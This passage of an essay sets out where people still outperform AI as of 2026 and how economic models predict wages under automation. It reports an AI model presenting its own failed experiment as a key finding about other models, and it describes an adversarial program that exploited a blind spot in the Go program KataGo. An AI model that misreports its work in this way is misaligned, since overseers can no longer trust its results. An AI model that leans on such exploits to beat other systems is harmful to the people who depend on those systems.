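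When the test launched in March 2026, the best models scored below 1 per cent. Chollet said rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Models made that improvement within six months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score with the standard software | Score when the model keeps its earlier reasoning |
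| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported on the same games |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the July score from OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. The two columns differ in the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard software, in the first column, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The software in the second column also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including TNW's own, compared 99.9 per cent in the second column with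 7.8 per cent in the first. With the standard software in both months, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

The standard software is the right choice for comparing different companies' models, but the second column is arguably fairer for comparing machines with people, because the human players kept their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, under those conditions, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC-AGI-3's designers had expected that machines able to finish the games would still need many more actions than people, but found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

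The human standard is also less demanding than "humans can solve 100 per cent" suggests. At least one person solved each environment, but not necessarily the same person each time, and the median excludes players who gave up. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* also questions the earlier version's human baseline, partly because some puzzles are ambiguous by design.

People no longer outperform machines at these games, but they still cost less. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost nearly $19,000, or at least $139 or so per environment, since there were 135. The ARC Prize Foundation paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. It does not regard the machine result as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

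### Long projects and research judgment

People still lead at long tasks where much of the difficulty is deciding what to do. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, so a score of 100 per cent means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent in October. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

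The errors went beyond simple slips. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts to follow but produced a badly cluttered graphic, while a human designer drew a clean one.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.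 They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to improve that work unaided.

Other tests of office work give low scores too, though they are difficult to compare.

- In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of a set of real freelance projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept, according to Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*.
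- In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on 3 per cent of projects that each represented several weeks of work, with the facts scattered across emails, messages and spreadsheets. This comes from The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.
- In July agents completed about a quarter of a set of assignments from working professionals, as described in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.
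- In November the best model passed 12 per cent of GDPx, whose tasks can run for eight hours in a simulated workplace. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

These figures do not form a trend because each comes from a different test with its own passing standard. Most also lack a human score. One GDPx task gives the model about 2,000 files to search in the middle of a private equity deal. A junior associate with eight hours might also miss something, so the 12 per cent figure shows a human lead only if people would do better under the same conditions. Epoch's standard is more informative because it describes work that its staff produce, although Epoch did not grade a sample of employees in the same way.

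The best evidence that task length matters is now old, because it comes from models that date from 2024. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research tasks in which agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but people scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Since then, the length of the software tasks that models can complete has grown quickly, and so has their skill at long games. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which early choices affect much later ones, to winning over 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty.

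Task length alone may not explain why people still lead. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding, and worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment. A researcher who chooses a dull question doesn't find out right away, as a player who loses a game does. The business professor Ethan Mollick has a similar impression of Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he writes that it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but still falls well behind in important parts of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are harder to describe now that simple errors no longer explain them.

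### Learning on the job

A new employee makes fewer mistakes in the tenth week than in the first, but most AI models do not improve this way. Developers stop adjusting a model's internal numbers before release, so the model loses what a customer teaches it unless another program saves it as text. Developers could keep adjusting the numbers, but training on new material tends to damage what a network learned earlier. This damage, called *catastrophic forgetting*, is a form of the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues described.

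Models also need far more training material than people do. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, Margondai and colleagues write, while developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. GPT-6 Astra needed enormous training before it saw the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it then learned each one in fewer actions than a typical person. Perhaps people learn more from little experience over a lifetime, while machines have caught up at learning within a single puzzle.

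Few studies measure learning over months. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but that result is more than a year old, and better record-keeping has helped models since then. OpenAI found that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. That shows how much a model gains from remembering the last hour, but not whether it would get better at an accountant's job between January and June, as a trainee usually does. People very probably still lead here, but nobody can say by how much.

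### Tricks that beat a champion program

Go was a standard example of a game too subtle for computers until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. KataGo, a later program that anyone can download, plays at a superhuman level. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program only to exploit KataGo's mistakes, and it eventually won more than 97 per cent of their games. It got KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023 without a computer's help during play.

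Pelrine's success against KataGo is an odd sort of human lead, because a machine had found the trick and could use it too. But that program was a weak player that ordinary amateurs could beat. The human lead, if it is one, is that human players do not overlook a huge ring of their own stones as KataGo did. KataGo had learned mainly from games against copies of itself, in which no opponent had tried the trick.

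In 2024 Gleave's group tested three ways of defending Go programs, including training against the trick itself, and newly trained attackers still won most games against each. Those experiments are two years old and concern one family of programs, so they can't establish how easily people could fool the best models of late 2026. They show that a program with a very high average performance can still fail in a way that an opponent can trigger at will. That failure matters more than the average to anyone who relies on a program against hostile people.

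Margondai and colleagues cite older evidence of a related weakness, a 2024 finding that language models tended to state 80 to 100 per cent confidence whether or not they were right. GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment suggests the problem persists, since the model treated its own mistake as a discovery.

| Skill | Human baseline | Machine result | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks | 100%, assumed | 12% | 2026 |
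| Unfamiliar games, standard software | Somebody solved every game | 81.2% | December 2026 |
| Unfamiliar games, earlier reasoning kept | Somebody solved every game | 100% | December 2026 |
| Epoch AI's own work | 100%, the standard for staff | 82% at best, with no task passed | November 2026 |
| Storing new long-term memories | Full marks for a well-educated adult | Zero, for GPT-5 | 2025 |
| Seeing the ring trick in Go | Ordinary players see it | KataGo lost 14 of 15 games to an amateur | 2023 |

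### Where machines have recently moved ahead

Machines have quickly passed people at other skills over the same period. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the computing took days. A year later, a DeepMind model earned 35 points working from the ordinary text within the human time limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz.

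An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. Weather forecasters had relied on computers for decades but still improved on the results. In September 2026 the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported that DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent five days ahead.

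Margondai and colleagues find that machines have repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level or above in one or two years. On ARC-AGI-3 this took about half a year. These are all clean tasks in Wiblin's sense, unlike research judgment and housework. A computer can check a proof or test a program in moments, and a storm forecast can be compared with the actual weather within days. If quick checking is the main reason for this progress, people should keep their leads longest in work like research, where a good result takes months to recognise, and housework, where each attempt needs a real kitchen.

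### Choosing tests that machines fail

The skills where people still lead are not a fair sample of human skills. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted by Willison (2025), said that ARC-AGI deliberately focuses on tasks that are relatively easy for people and hard or impossible for AI. That is a sensible way to find out what models lack. But because the tasks were chosen partly for being hard for AI, a model's low score on them can't show that people lead at most things.

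A test made up only of skills at which machines fail doesn't show how many such skills are left. If people lead at 100 skills one year and 50 the next, and a designer picks ten of them for a test each year, machines will do badly on both tests even though half the leads have disappeared. Something like this happens with ARC-AGI, where machines scored close to zero when the second and third versions appeared. According to Faisal, the foundation plans a fourth for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require genuinely new ideas, and machines will presumably do badly on that at first.

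Epoch's result has the same problem on a smaller scale. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Every model did fail every remaining task, but the result would have been less striking if Epoch had kept the task that a model could do.

Ordinary benchmarks have the opposite bias, because they contain too many clean tasks, at which machines do best. Hong and colleagues give this as one reason high scores have not had more effect on the economy. It makes lists of machine victories look too useful, so it does not neatly cancel the first bias, which makes lists of human leads look too durable.

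### Predictions that held

Lists of skills that machines have mastered also leave out the predictions that held up. Writers on AI like to quote Levy and Murnane's doubt that computers could handle a left turn across traffic, because cars now make that turn. They seldom mention that the same economists correctly expected cleaning to remain hard to automate, or that Frey and Osborne correctly expected the same of dexterity.

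Histories of the subject also tend to leave out the people who promised too much. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost forty, so Dreyfus was right to scoff at the timetable. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. A history that included these forecasts would show that people have both overestimated and underestimated how hard it is for machines to match human skills.

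A prediction that machines will never acquire a skill can only be proved wrong, because a machine might always acquire the skill later. Every settled prediction in a complete list would therefore be a failure, even if half of all such predictions were correct. The failures in the table above show that people can't recognise an impossible task by imagining how hard it would be to program, but not what proportion of these predictions are false.

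### What the fallen skills reveal about the last one

The remaining skills are also likely to be harder for machines than those they have already matched, because machines tend to acquire the easier skills first. Their past successes are therefore weaker evidence that they will match the rest than the number of successes suggests. Similarly, someone who has opened 99 of 100 locks with the same set of keys should be less confident about the last one than that record suggests, because every key has already failed to open it.

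The effect can be calculated. As before, *q* is the chance that machines never overtake people at a given skill, judged before any machine has tried. Let *s* be the share of the other skills, the ones that machines will eventually master, at which people still lead today. If someone picks a skill at which people still lead, and knows nothing else about it, the chance that the lead is permanent is

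*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*).

If machines have already mastered nine in ten of the skills they ever will, then *s* is 0.1 and the answer depends heavily on *q*.

| Chance at the start that a skill is out of reach (*q*) | Chance that a surviving human lead is permanent |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0 | 0 |

If *q*, the share of skills at the start that machines will never match, is 10 per cent, then a skill in which people still lead is about five times as likely to be permanent as one chosen at the start. This is because machines have matched nine in ten of the vulnerable skills and none of the permanent ones. But if *q* is zero, a remaining human lead shows only that the skill takes machines longer to match.

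The record does limit how large *q* can be. If machines have overtaken people at 90 of 100 skills, at most ten human leads can be permanent, so *q* is at most 10 per cent. That limit falls each time machines overtake people at another skill, but it stays above zero as long as people lead at any. If people lead at only one of the hundred, *q* could be either zero or one per cent, so the record can't show whether that last lead is permanent.

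The last skill that machines cannot match could differ from earlier ones in why it has held out. If the reason is a shortage of training data, a model that forgets or a robot that costs too much, the skill may not stay out of reach, since engineers have removed obstacles of that kind before. The failed predictions of 1950 to 2013 are strong evidence against relying on such reasons. They are much weaker evidence against a proof that no machine could do the task, though such a proof would have to explain why a brain can.

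## Whether some tasks always remain for people, and what they pay

A task that only people can do may pay very well or hardly at all, depending on how many machines are doing the other tasks and how many people can do the one that remains. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use an economic model to show why. They divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs. Adding a column of numbers takes a machine very little computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal, although most people find walking easier.

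At any date, machines in the model can do every task below some threshold of complexity and no task above it. The threshold rises exponentially, as computing power has done. Total output is

*Y* = *A* [∫ *y*(*i*)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) dΦ(*i*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

Here *i* is a task's complexity, *y*(*i*) is the amount of work that goes into each task of that complexity, and Φ(*i*) is the share of tasks no more complex than *i*. The integral adds up the work on every task. *A* is overall productivity, and *σ* measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Korinek and Suh set *σ* below 1, so output needs all the tasks, as a restaurant needs both cooking and washing-up.

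If *I* is the threshold, *k*(*i*) the hours of machine work on a task and *ℓ*(*i*) the hours of human work, then

*y*(*i*) = *k*(*i*) + *ℓ*(*i*) when *i* is below *I*, and *y*(*i*) = *ℓ*(*i*) otherwise.

In this model, an hour of machine work is exactly as good as an hour of human work on tasks below the threshold and useless on the rest, so machines never surpass people at any task.

### What the last task pays

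In the simplest, most extreme case, *σ* is zero and output needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Suppose each unit of output takes one hour of each of 100 tasks. Machines can do only 99 of the tasks, any person can do the last one, and people supply 100 hours of labour in total.

With 990 machine-hours and 100 hours of human labour, the economy has 1,090 hours of work, enough for 10.9 units of output. People spend 10.9 hours on the task that only they can do and the other 89.1 on tasks that machines can also do. One more hour of either kind would add 0.01 units of output, so competing employers pay that amount for an hour of labour or a machine-hour.

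With 19,800 machine-hours, the machines could do their 99 tasks for 200 units, but people can do the last task for only 100, so output is 100. The last task is now a *bottleneck task*, one that limits total output no matter how much of the other tasks gets done. An extra hour of labour would add one unit of output, so it earns 1 unit. People have the same one unmatched skill as before, but it now pays a hundred times as much.

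Labour starts to earn more than machines when machine-hours pass 9,900. At that point there are 99 machine-hours for each hour of labour and 99 automated tasks for each human one. In general, labour earns more than machines only if the ratio of machine-hours to labour-hours is higher than Φ(*I*)/(1 − Φ(*I*)), the ratio of automated tasks to human ones. Korinek and Suh prove that this threshold is the same for any *σ* above zero.

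Further automation and further machines push pay in opposite directions.

| Tasks machines can do | Machine-hours | Output | Pay for an hour of labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 990 | 10.9 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 19,800 | 100 | 1 |
| 99½ | 19,800 | 199 | 0.01 |
| 99½ | 39,800 | 200 | 2 |
| All 100 | 39,800 | 399 | 0.01 |

In the fourth row, engineers have automated half of the last task. Output almost doubles, but pay falls by 99 per cent because the remaining half no longer keeps everyone busy and people again compete with machines. In the fifth row, investors have doubled the number of machines, and pay rises to twice its earlier peak. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Full automation ends the race, and pay returns to its level before there were any machines.

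In the rows where people earn most, the surplus machines bring in no income, so investors would stop paying for them. If a machine-hour costs 0.002 to provide and machines can do 99 tasks, investors would stop at 9,900 hours. The machines' owners would then receive 99 × 0.002, or 0.198, from each unit of output, leaving 0.802 for the worker. That is less than the pay in the table but still eighty times what workers earned when there were few machines.

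A bigger weakness of the example is its assumption that everyone can do the last task. Suppose instead that only some people can do it, that they supply ten of the 100 human hours, and that there are 19,800 machine-hours. Output is then 10, and those people earn 1 an hour. The others compete with idle machines and earn nothing. They would earn something if the proportions were less rigid, but Korinek and Suh reach a similar conclusion when they let workers differ in skill. In their model, the income of a shrinking group at the top could rise without limit while everyone else earned no more than a machine.

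Labour has long been a bottleneck. Korinek (2024) writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that before the industrial era, land was scarce and most people earned just enough to survive. Industry made machines plentiful and labour scarce. Output in advanced countries has since grown about twentyfold, and wages have risen with it. In his account, people became well paid because the economy could add machines faster than it could add workers.

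### Whether the hard tasks run out

If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, some are always above the threshold of what machines can do, so people always have work. If there is a limit, the threshold eventually passes it. Machines can then do every task, and wages collapse to what a machine earns.

Korinek and Suh expect a limit because the brain can perform only so much computation, which caps the complexity of the tasks people can do. This seems right, and it makes the unlimited case hard to interpret, since a person with a finite brain could not do a task of unlimited complexity either. Korinek and Suh suggest that law or custom could instead provide an endless supply of human work.

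It is less certain that a finite brain implies full automation in finite time. Computing power would have to keep growing until it passed the limit, and growth could stop earlier if chips or electricity became too expensive. The model also assumes that a machine-hour costs the same on easy and hard tasks. Korinek wrote in 2024 that the largest AI models were rapidly approaching the best estimates of the complexity of the human brain's networks. But robots still fail at most housework, so a network of that size is not enough by itself.

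Wages in the model can collapse well before machines can do every task. In one illustration, with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that depend strongly on one another, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 per cent by the time the share reaches 91 per cent. At that point people earn no more than machines, even though only people can do the remaining 9 per cent of tasks.

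If machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks every year, people always remain better at some tasks, but their wages can still fall to the cost of using a machine. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages keep growing in the long run if that percentage is below 18, and grow fastest when it is 9. Above 18 per cent, investors cannot build machines quickly enough to keep labour scarce, so wages fall to the cost of using a machine and stay there.

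The paper simulates four scenarios. It defines AGI as AI that can perform all the tasks people can, and its two dates for AGI come from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that it might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
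| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, and the rest slowly without end | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In the fourth scenario, machines never match a few human skills. For several years, though, those skills pay no more than a machine earns, because there are too many workers for the work that only people can do. Pay recovers once investors have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

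These simulations show what can follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Two extensions in the same paper have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to what a machine earns, even when human tasks never run out, because the shortage limits how many machines are worth building. If machines also automate research, *A* can grow so fast that wages rise again after collapsing.

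### Reserving tasks for people

A society could keep some work for people by refusing to automate certain tasks, whether from taste or on principle. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic jobs" if people keep them after machines can do them equally well. In their model, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing if enough tasks are reserved for people, whatever the reason.

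They also work out what a government would do if it cared only about wage growth. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would leave automation alone for 14 years and then slow it down, so that wages would keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output that full automation would have made possible.

The formula probably exaggerates how much reserved jobs can raise wages in general. It treats every task as essential to all output, so a shortage of judges would hold up bread production, but real bakeries need very little from judges or priests. A reserved job can still pay well if the public wants more of the service than the available people can provide, but it would not raise everyone else's pay the way a true bottleneck does.

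### Whether new kinds of work keep appearing

Korinek and Suh's model has a fixed list of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, argue that an economy also creates new tasks, and that people start with a comparative advantage in them. Automation pushes workers out of old tasks and makes labour cheaper to employ, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to create work for people. Automation and the creation of new tasks can therefore stay in balance indefinitely, even though machines eventually take over each task.

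This balance depends on the price of machines. In the same model, every task ends up automated if the long-run cost of renting capital is low enough compared with wages. Computing has become cheaper very quickly, so it is far from obvious that capital will stay expensive enough to keep the balance.

New work has been important in the past. Between 2011 and 2023, about 18 per cent of American workers had jobs introduced since 1970, according to the Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary of research by David Autor and three colleagues. "Mental health aide" was a new job title in 1970 and "conference planner" in 1990. Workers in new jobs earn more than similar workers in old ones, especially when the job arose from a new technology. The extra pay shrinks as more people learn the skill, which suggests it comes from scarcity.

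Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) found in *Automation and New Tasks* that, over the previous three decades, automation had displaced American workers faster than before, while new tasks had created less replacement work. New jobs go disproportionately to the young and the highly educated. For people without a college degree, recent new work has mostly been in health and personal services, and it tends to pay less than the new factory and office jobs of earlier decades.

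Korinek and Suh raise the more basic objection that new jobs are new combinations of old elementary tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems. A prompt engineer decides what result to aim for, drafts an instruction, types it, reads the answer, judges it and decides whether to try again. People did all these things long before language models existed. If machines can do every elementary task, they can do any job made from them, including jobs nobody has invented yet.

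Combining tasks may be a skill of its own, since today's models often do well at the parts of a project and badly at the whole. But people combine tasks by planning and keeping track of what they have done, and because a brain does these things too, Korinek and Suh can add them to the list of elementary tasks. Their objection seems correct for a world in which machines can do everything on that list. It applies much less to the years before then, when a new job may well include something that machines cannot yet do.

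During those years, how long people keep each new task matters most. Suppose new tasks equal to 1 per cent of the existing number appear every year, and people do all of them at first. If machines take over a tenth of people's tasks each year, the share of tasks done by people settles at about 9 per cent, and people keep a task for ten years on average. If machines take over half of them each year, the share settles at about 2 per cent, and people keep a task for two years on average. People always lead at something in both cases, but in the second, a worker who needs three years to train for a new task will usually find that machines have taken it over before the training ends.

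### Checking what machines produce

People may always be needed to decide whether a machine's output is good enough to use. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of having AI do a job is falling towards the price of computing, while the cost of checking the job depends on human time and experience. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely made things a person can check in seconds, such as pictures, chat and short pieces of code. A long financial analysis may take an expert days to check. They write that even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent that is essential human oversight limits growth. This is the 100-task example with checking as the last task.

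Machines can already check some work, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For work without a mechanical test, Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker tends to have the same blind spots as the AI that did the job. Suppose a machine makes a serious error in 5 per cent of jobs. A checker that misses one error in ten, whoever made it, reduces the rate to 0.5 per cent. If the checker is a similar machine that misses eight in ten because it makes the same mistakes itself, the rate is still 4 per cent.

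This is a good reason to want a checker that works differently, which at present is often a person. But that doesn't mean the checker must always be human. A developer could train a second system on other data, or test the first one's predictions against what happened. Researchers can measure whether such systems would make sufficiently different mistakes.

Catalini and colleagues describe the remaining human roles as "each powerful, each precarious", for two reasons. They call the first the Missing Junior Loop. People learn to judge work by first doing a lot of it, so a law firm that gives all its routine drafting to AI will have few experienced lawyers in twenty years to check the drafts. They call the second the Codifier's Curse. Experts who check AI output leave a record of their judgments, which companies can use to train a replacement. Each expert may gain by selling this knowledge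 even though experts as a group lose. The economists see ways to slow the decline, such as having beginners practise on realistic cases that AI generates.

There is some evidence that young people are having more trouble starting work. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, estimated how much of each American occupation's work AI became able to do as chatbots gave way to reasoning models and agents. Between early 2023 and mid-2026, the occupations where this share rose most did not lose employment overall, but they had about 8 per cent fewer workers under 30 for each additional 12 points of exposure on a 100-point scale. Unemployment among young people from these occupations did not rise, so employers seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than dismissed more. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time positions.

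This only partly fits the Missing Junior Loop. Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the fall. The fall was concentrated in customer service and office work, and among young people without degrees. Technical occupations, where many future checkers of AI output would presumably train, contributed little to it.

### When machines improve at what people do best

In Korinek and Suh's model, a machine that gets better at a task but still can't do it has no effect on anyone's pay. Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, show that such an improvement can affect pay when solving a problem takes two kinds of knowledge. Their machines have more of one kind than people do and less of the other. Nobody can tell in advance who can solve a given problem, so workers have to ask for help, which takes time.

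Suppose a firm plans inheritances. Each case requires knowledge of tax law and understanding of the family, and its difficulty in each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An adviser or machine solves a case if their knowledge at least equals its difficulty in both. An adviser with 0.2 in tax law and 0.8 in understanding families solves 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent, of cases alone. A machine with 0.9 and 0.4 solves 36 per cent. Answering a question takes half as long as working on a case. Machines are plentiful and firms compete for workers, so the adviser earns everything her work adds.

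Suppose first that the adviser and the machine can combine partial solutions, with the machine handling the tax and the adviser handling the family. Their chances of success are 0.9 on the tax and 0.8 on the family, so together they solve 72 per cent of cases. The firm does best by having machines try every case and referring the 64 per cent they can't solve to the adviser for help. Her help solves 36 of every 64 such cases. She can answer two questions in the time it takes to work on one case, so she earns 2 × 36/64, or about 1.13 solved cases.

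Now the machine's understanding of families improves from 0.4 to 0.6, which is still below hers. Together they still solve 72 per cent of cases, but the machine now solves 54 per cent alone, so her help adds only 18 percentage points. Her pay falls to 0.78.

In the other version of the model, the adviser and the machines can exchange only complete solutions. She can no longer help with a case whose tax law is beyond her, so having the machines ask her rarely helps. The firm does better if she tries each case first and asks a machine when she fails. Before the improvement, at least one of them can solve 44 per cent of cases. She asks for help with 84 per cent of her cases, which costs 0.15 in machine time, so her pay is 0.29. After the improvement, the share that at least one of them can solve rises to 58 per cent. The machine time costs more, at 0.23, but her pay rises to 0.35.

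| | Pay when the machine scores 0.4 on families | Pay when it scores 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They can combine partial solutions | 1.13 | 0.78 |
| They can share only whole solutions | 0.29 | 0.35 |

When people and machines can combine their knowledge, the adviser is valuable because of the machine's weakness, and her pay falls as that weakness shrinks. When they can't, the same weakness spoils complete solutions that she could have used, so her pay can rise as it shrinks. Ide and Talamàs prove that the first result always holds when people and machines work together in this way. The second depends on the numbers and is certain only if the machine is far enough ahead in its strong dimension. Improving the machine at what it already does best, here tax law, raises her pay in both cases.

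The two versions also differ in which AI would be best for her pay. If she and the AI can combine partial solutions, she earns the most, 1.6, when it knows everything about tax and nothing about families. If they can't, her pay peaks at 0.58, with an AI that knows everything about both. *Jaggedness* can therefore help workers or hurt them. A human lead can also lose much of its value long before its crossing time, since pay in the first version fell by almost a third while the adviser stayed clearly ahead.

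The model leaves out differences between people, so it can't show who would gain and who would lose. Ide and Talamàs say researchers still need to find out which kinds of work allow people and AI to combine partial solutions.

### Chess teams

In centaur chess, people and chess programs play together as a team. Kasparov introduced an early form in 1998. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that such teams consistently took first place in eight open tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although the best programs were already stronger than any human. The players said it was important to know when to trust the machine.

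A single chess move is a whole solution, and the person either accepts the program's suggestion or does not. But over a whole game, a team that takes some moves from the program and others from the person can win when neither would have won alone, so the partners are combining partial solutions. If so, the model implies that the person should become less valuable as programs improve at what they used to do badly, which is roughly what happened in centaur chess.

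Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulations to test the effect of unequal strength. They paired Maia, a chess program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. When the two proposed different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. Against the same opponent, Maia scored 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35, where 1 means winning every game. Choosing at random gave a score between the two. Using a strong chess program as manager raised the score to about 0.50 at best, and a manager trained only to recognise which partner to trust reached 0.54.

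The advantage disappeared as Leela became stronger. Both managers still beat a moderately stronger Leela playing alone, but neither beat the two strongest versions. An idealised manager that could simulate the rest of the game, including the opponent's replies, still found useful moves from Maia, the weaker partner, but no manager that could play under normal conditions could tell when to use them.

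*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, reports that once strong programs took part, skill at ordinary chess predicted a team's results less well, and skill at choosing and adjusting the programs mattered more. The human lead therefore moved for a time from playing chess to managing programs, although probably few people made a living from either skill.

### Whether teams beat the better partner

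A person and a machine working together can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone. Suppose a machine gets 95 of 100 decisions right, and a person who reviews them corrects two of the five errors but wrongly overrules six of the good decisions. The team gets 91 right, which may be far more than the person would get alone. As the machine improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more good decisions to overrule by mistake.

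Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that teams of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners. Margondai and colleagues report that teams beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, but fell short by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was stronger.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract their results. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The researchers checked the agents' work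 on only a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and results varied widely between experiments. Still, the two reviews share almost no studies and agree on the main finding.

These results are a problem for Ide and Talamàs's model and for the hope that people will always improve a machine's work. Even in the model's less favourable version, a team solves every problem that either partner could solve alone. The average team in the experiments did worse than that, because people sometimes rejected the machine's good answers or accepted its bad ones. An employer with such a team would get better results by removing the weaker partner, which is increasingly often the person.

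Teams did better, on average, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But one would expect it from the 100-task example, in which people earn the most when they leave 99 tasks to the machines and spend all their time on the one machines can't do.

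## What people would do if machines were better at everything

Even if machines were better than people at every task, employers could still have a use for people's time. A machine busy with one job cannot do another in the same hour, so a person who does the second job saves machine time, which is worth paying for.

### Massages and reports

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or give 10 massages in an hour, and a person can write one report or give one massage. The machine has the absolute advantage in both. But each massage takes the machine six minutes, in which it could have written ten reports, while a person who gives a massage gives up only one report. People therefore have the comparative advantage in massage, although they are much slower at it.

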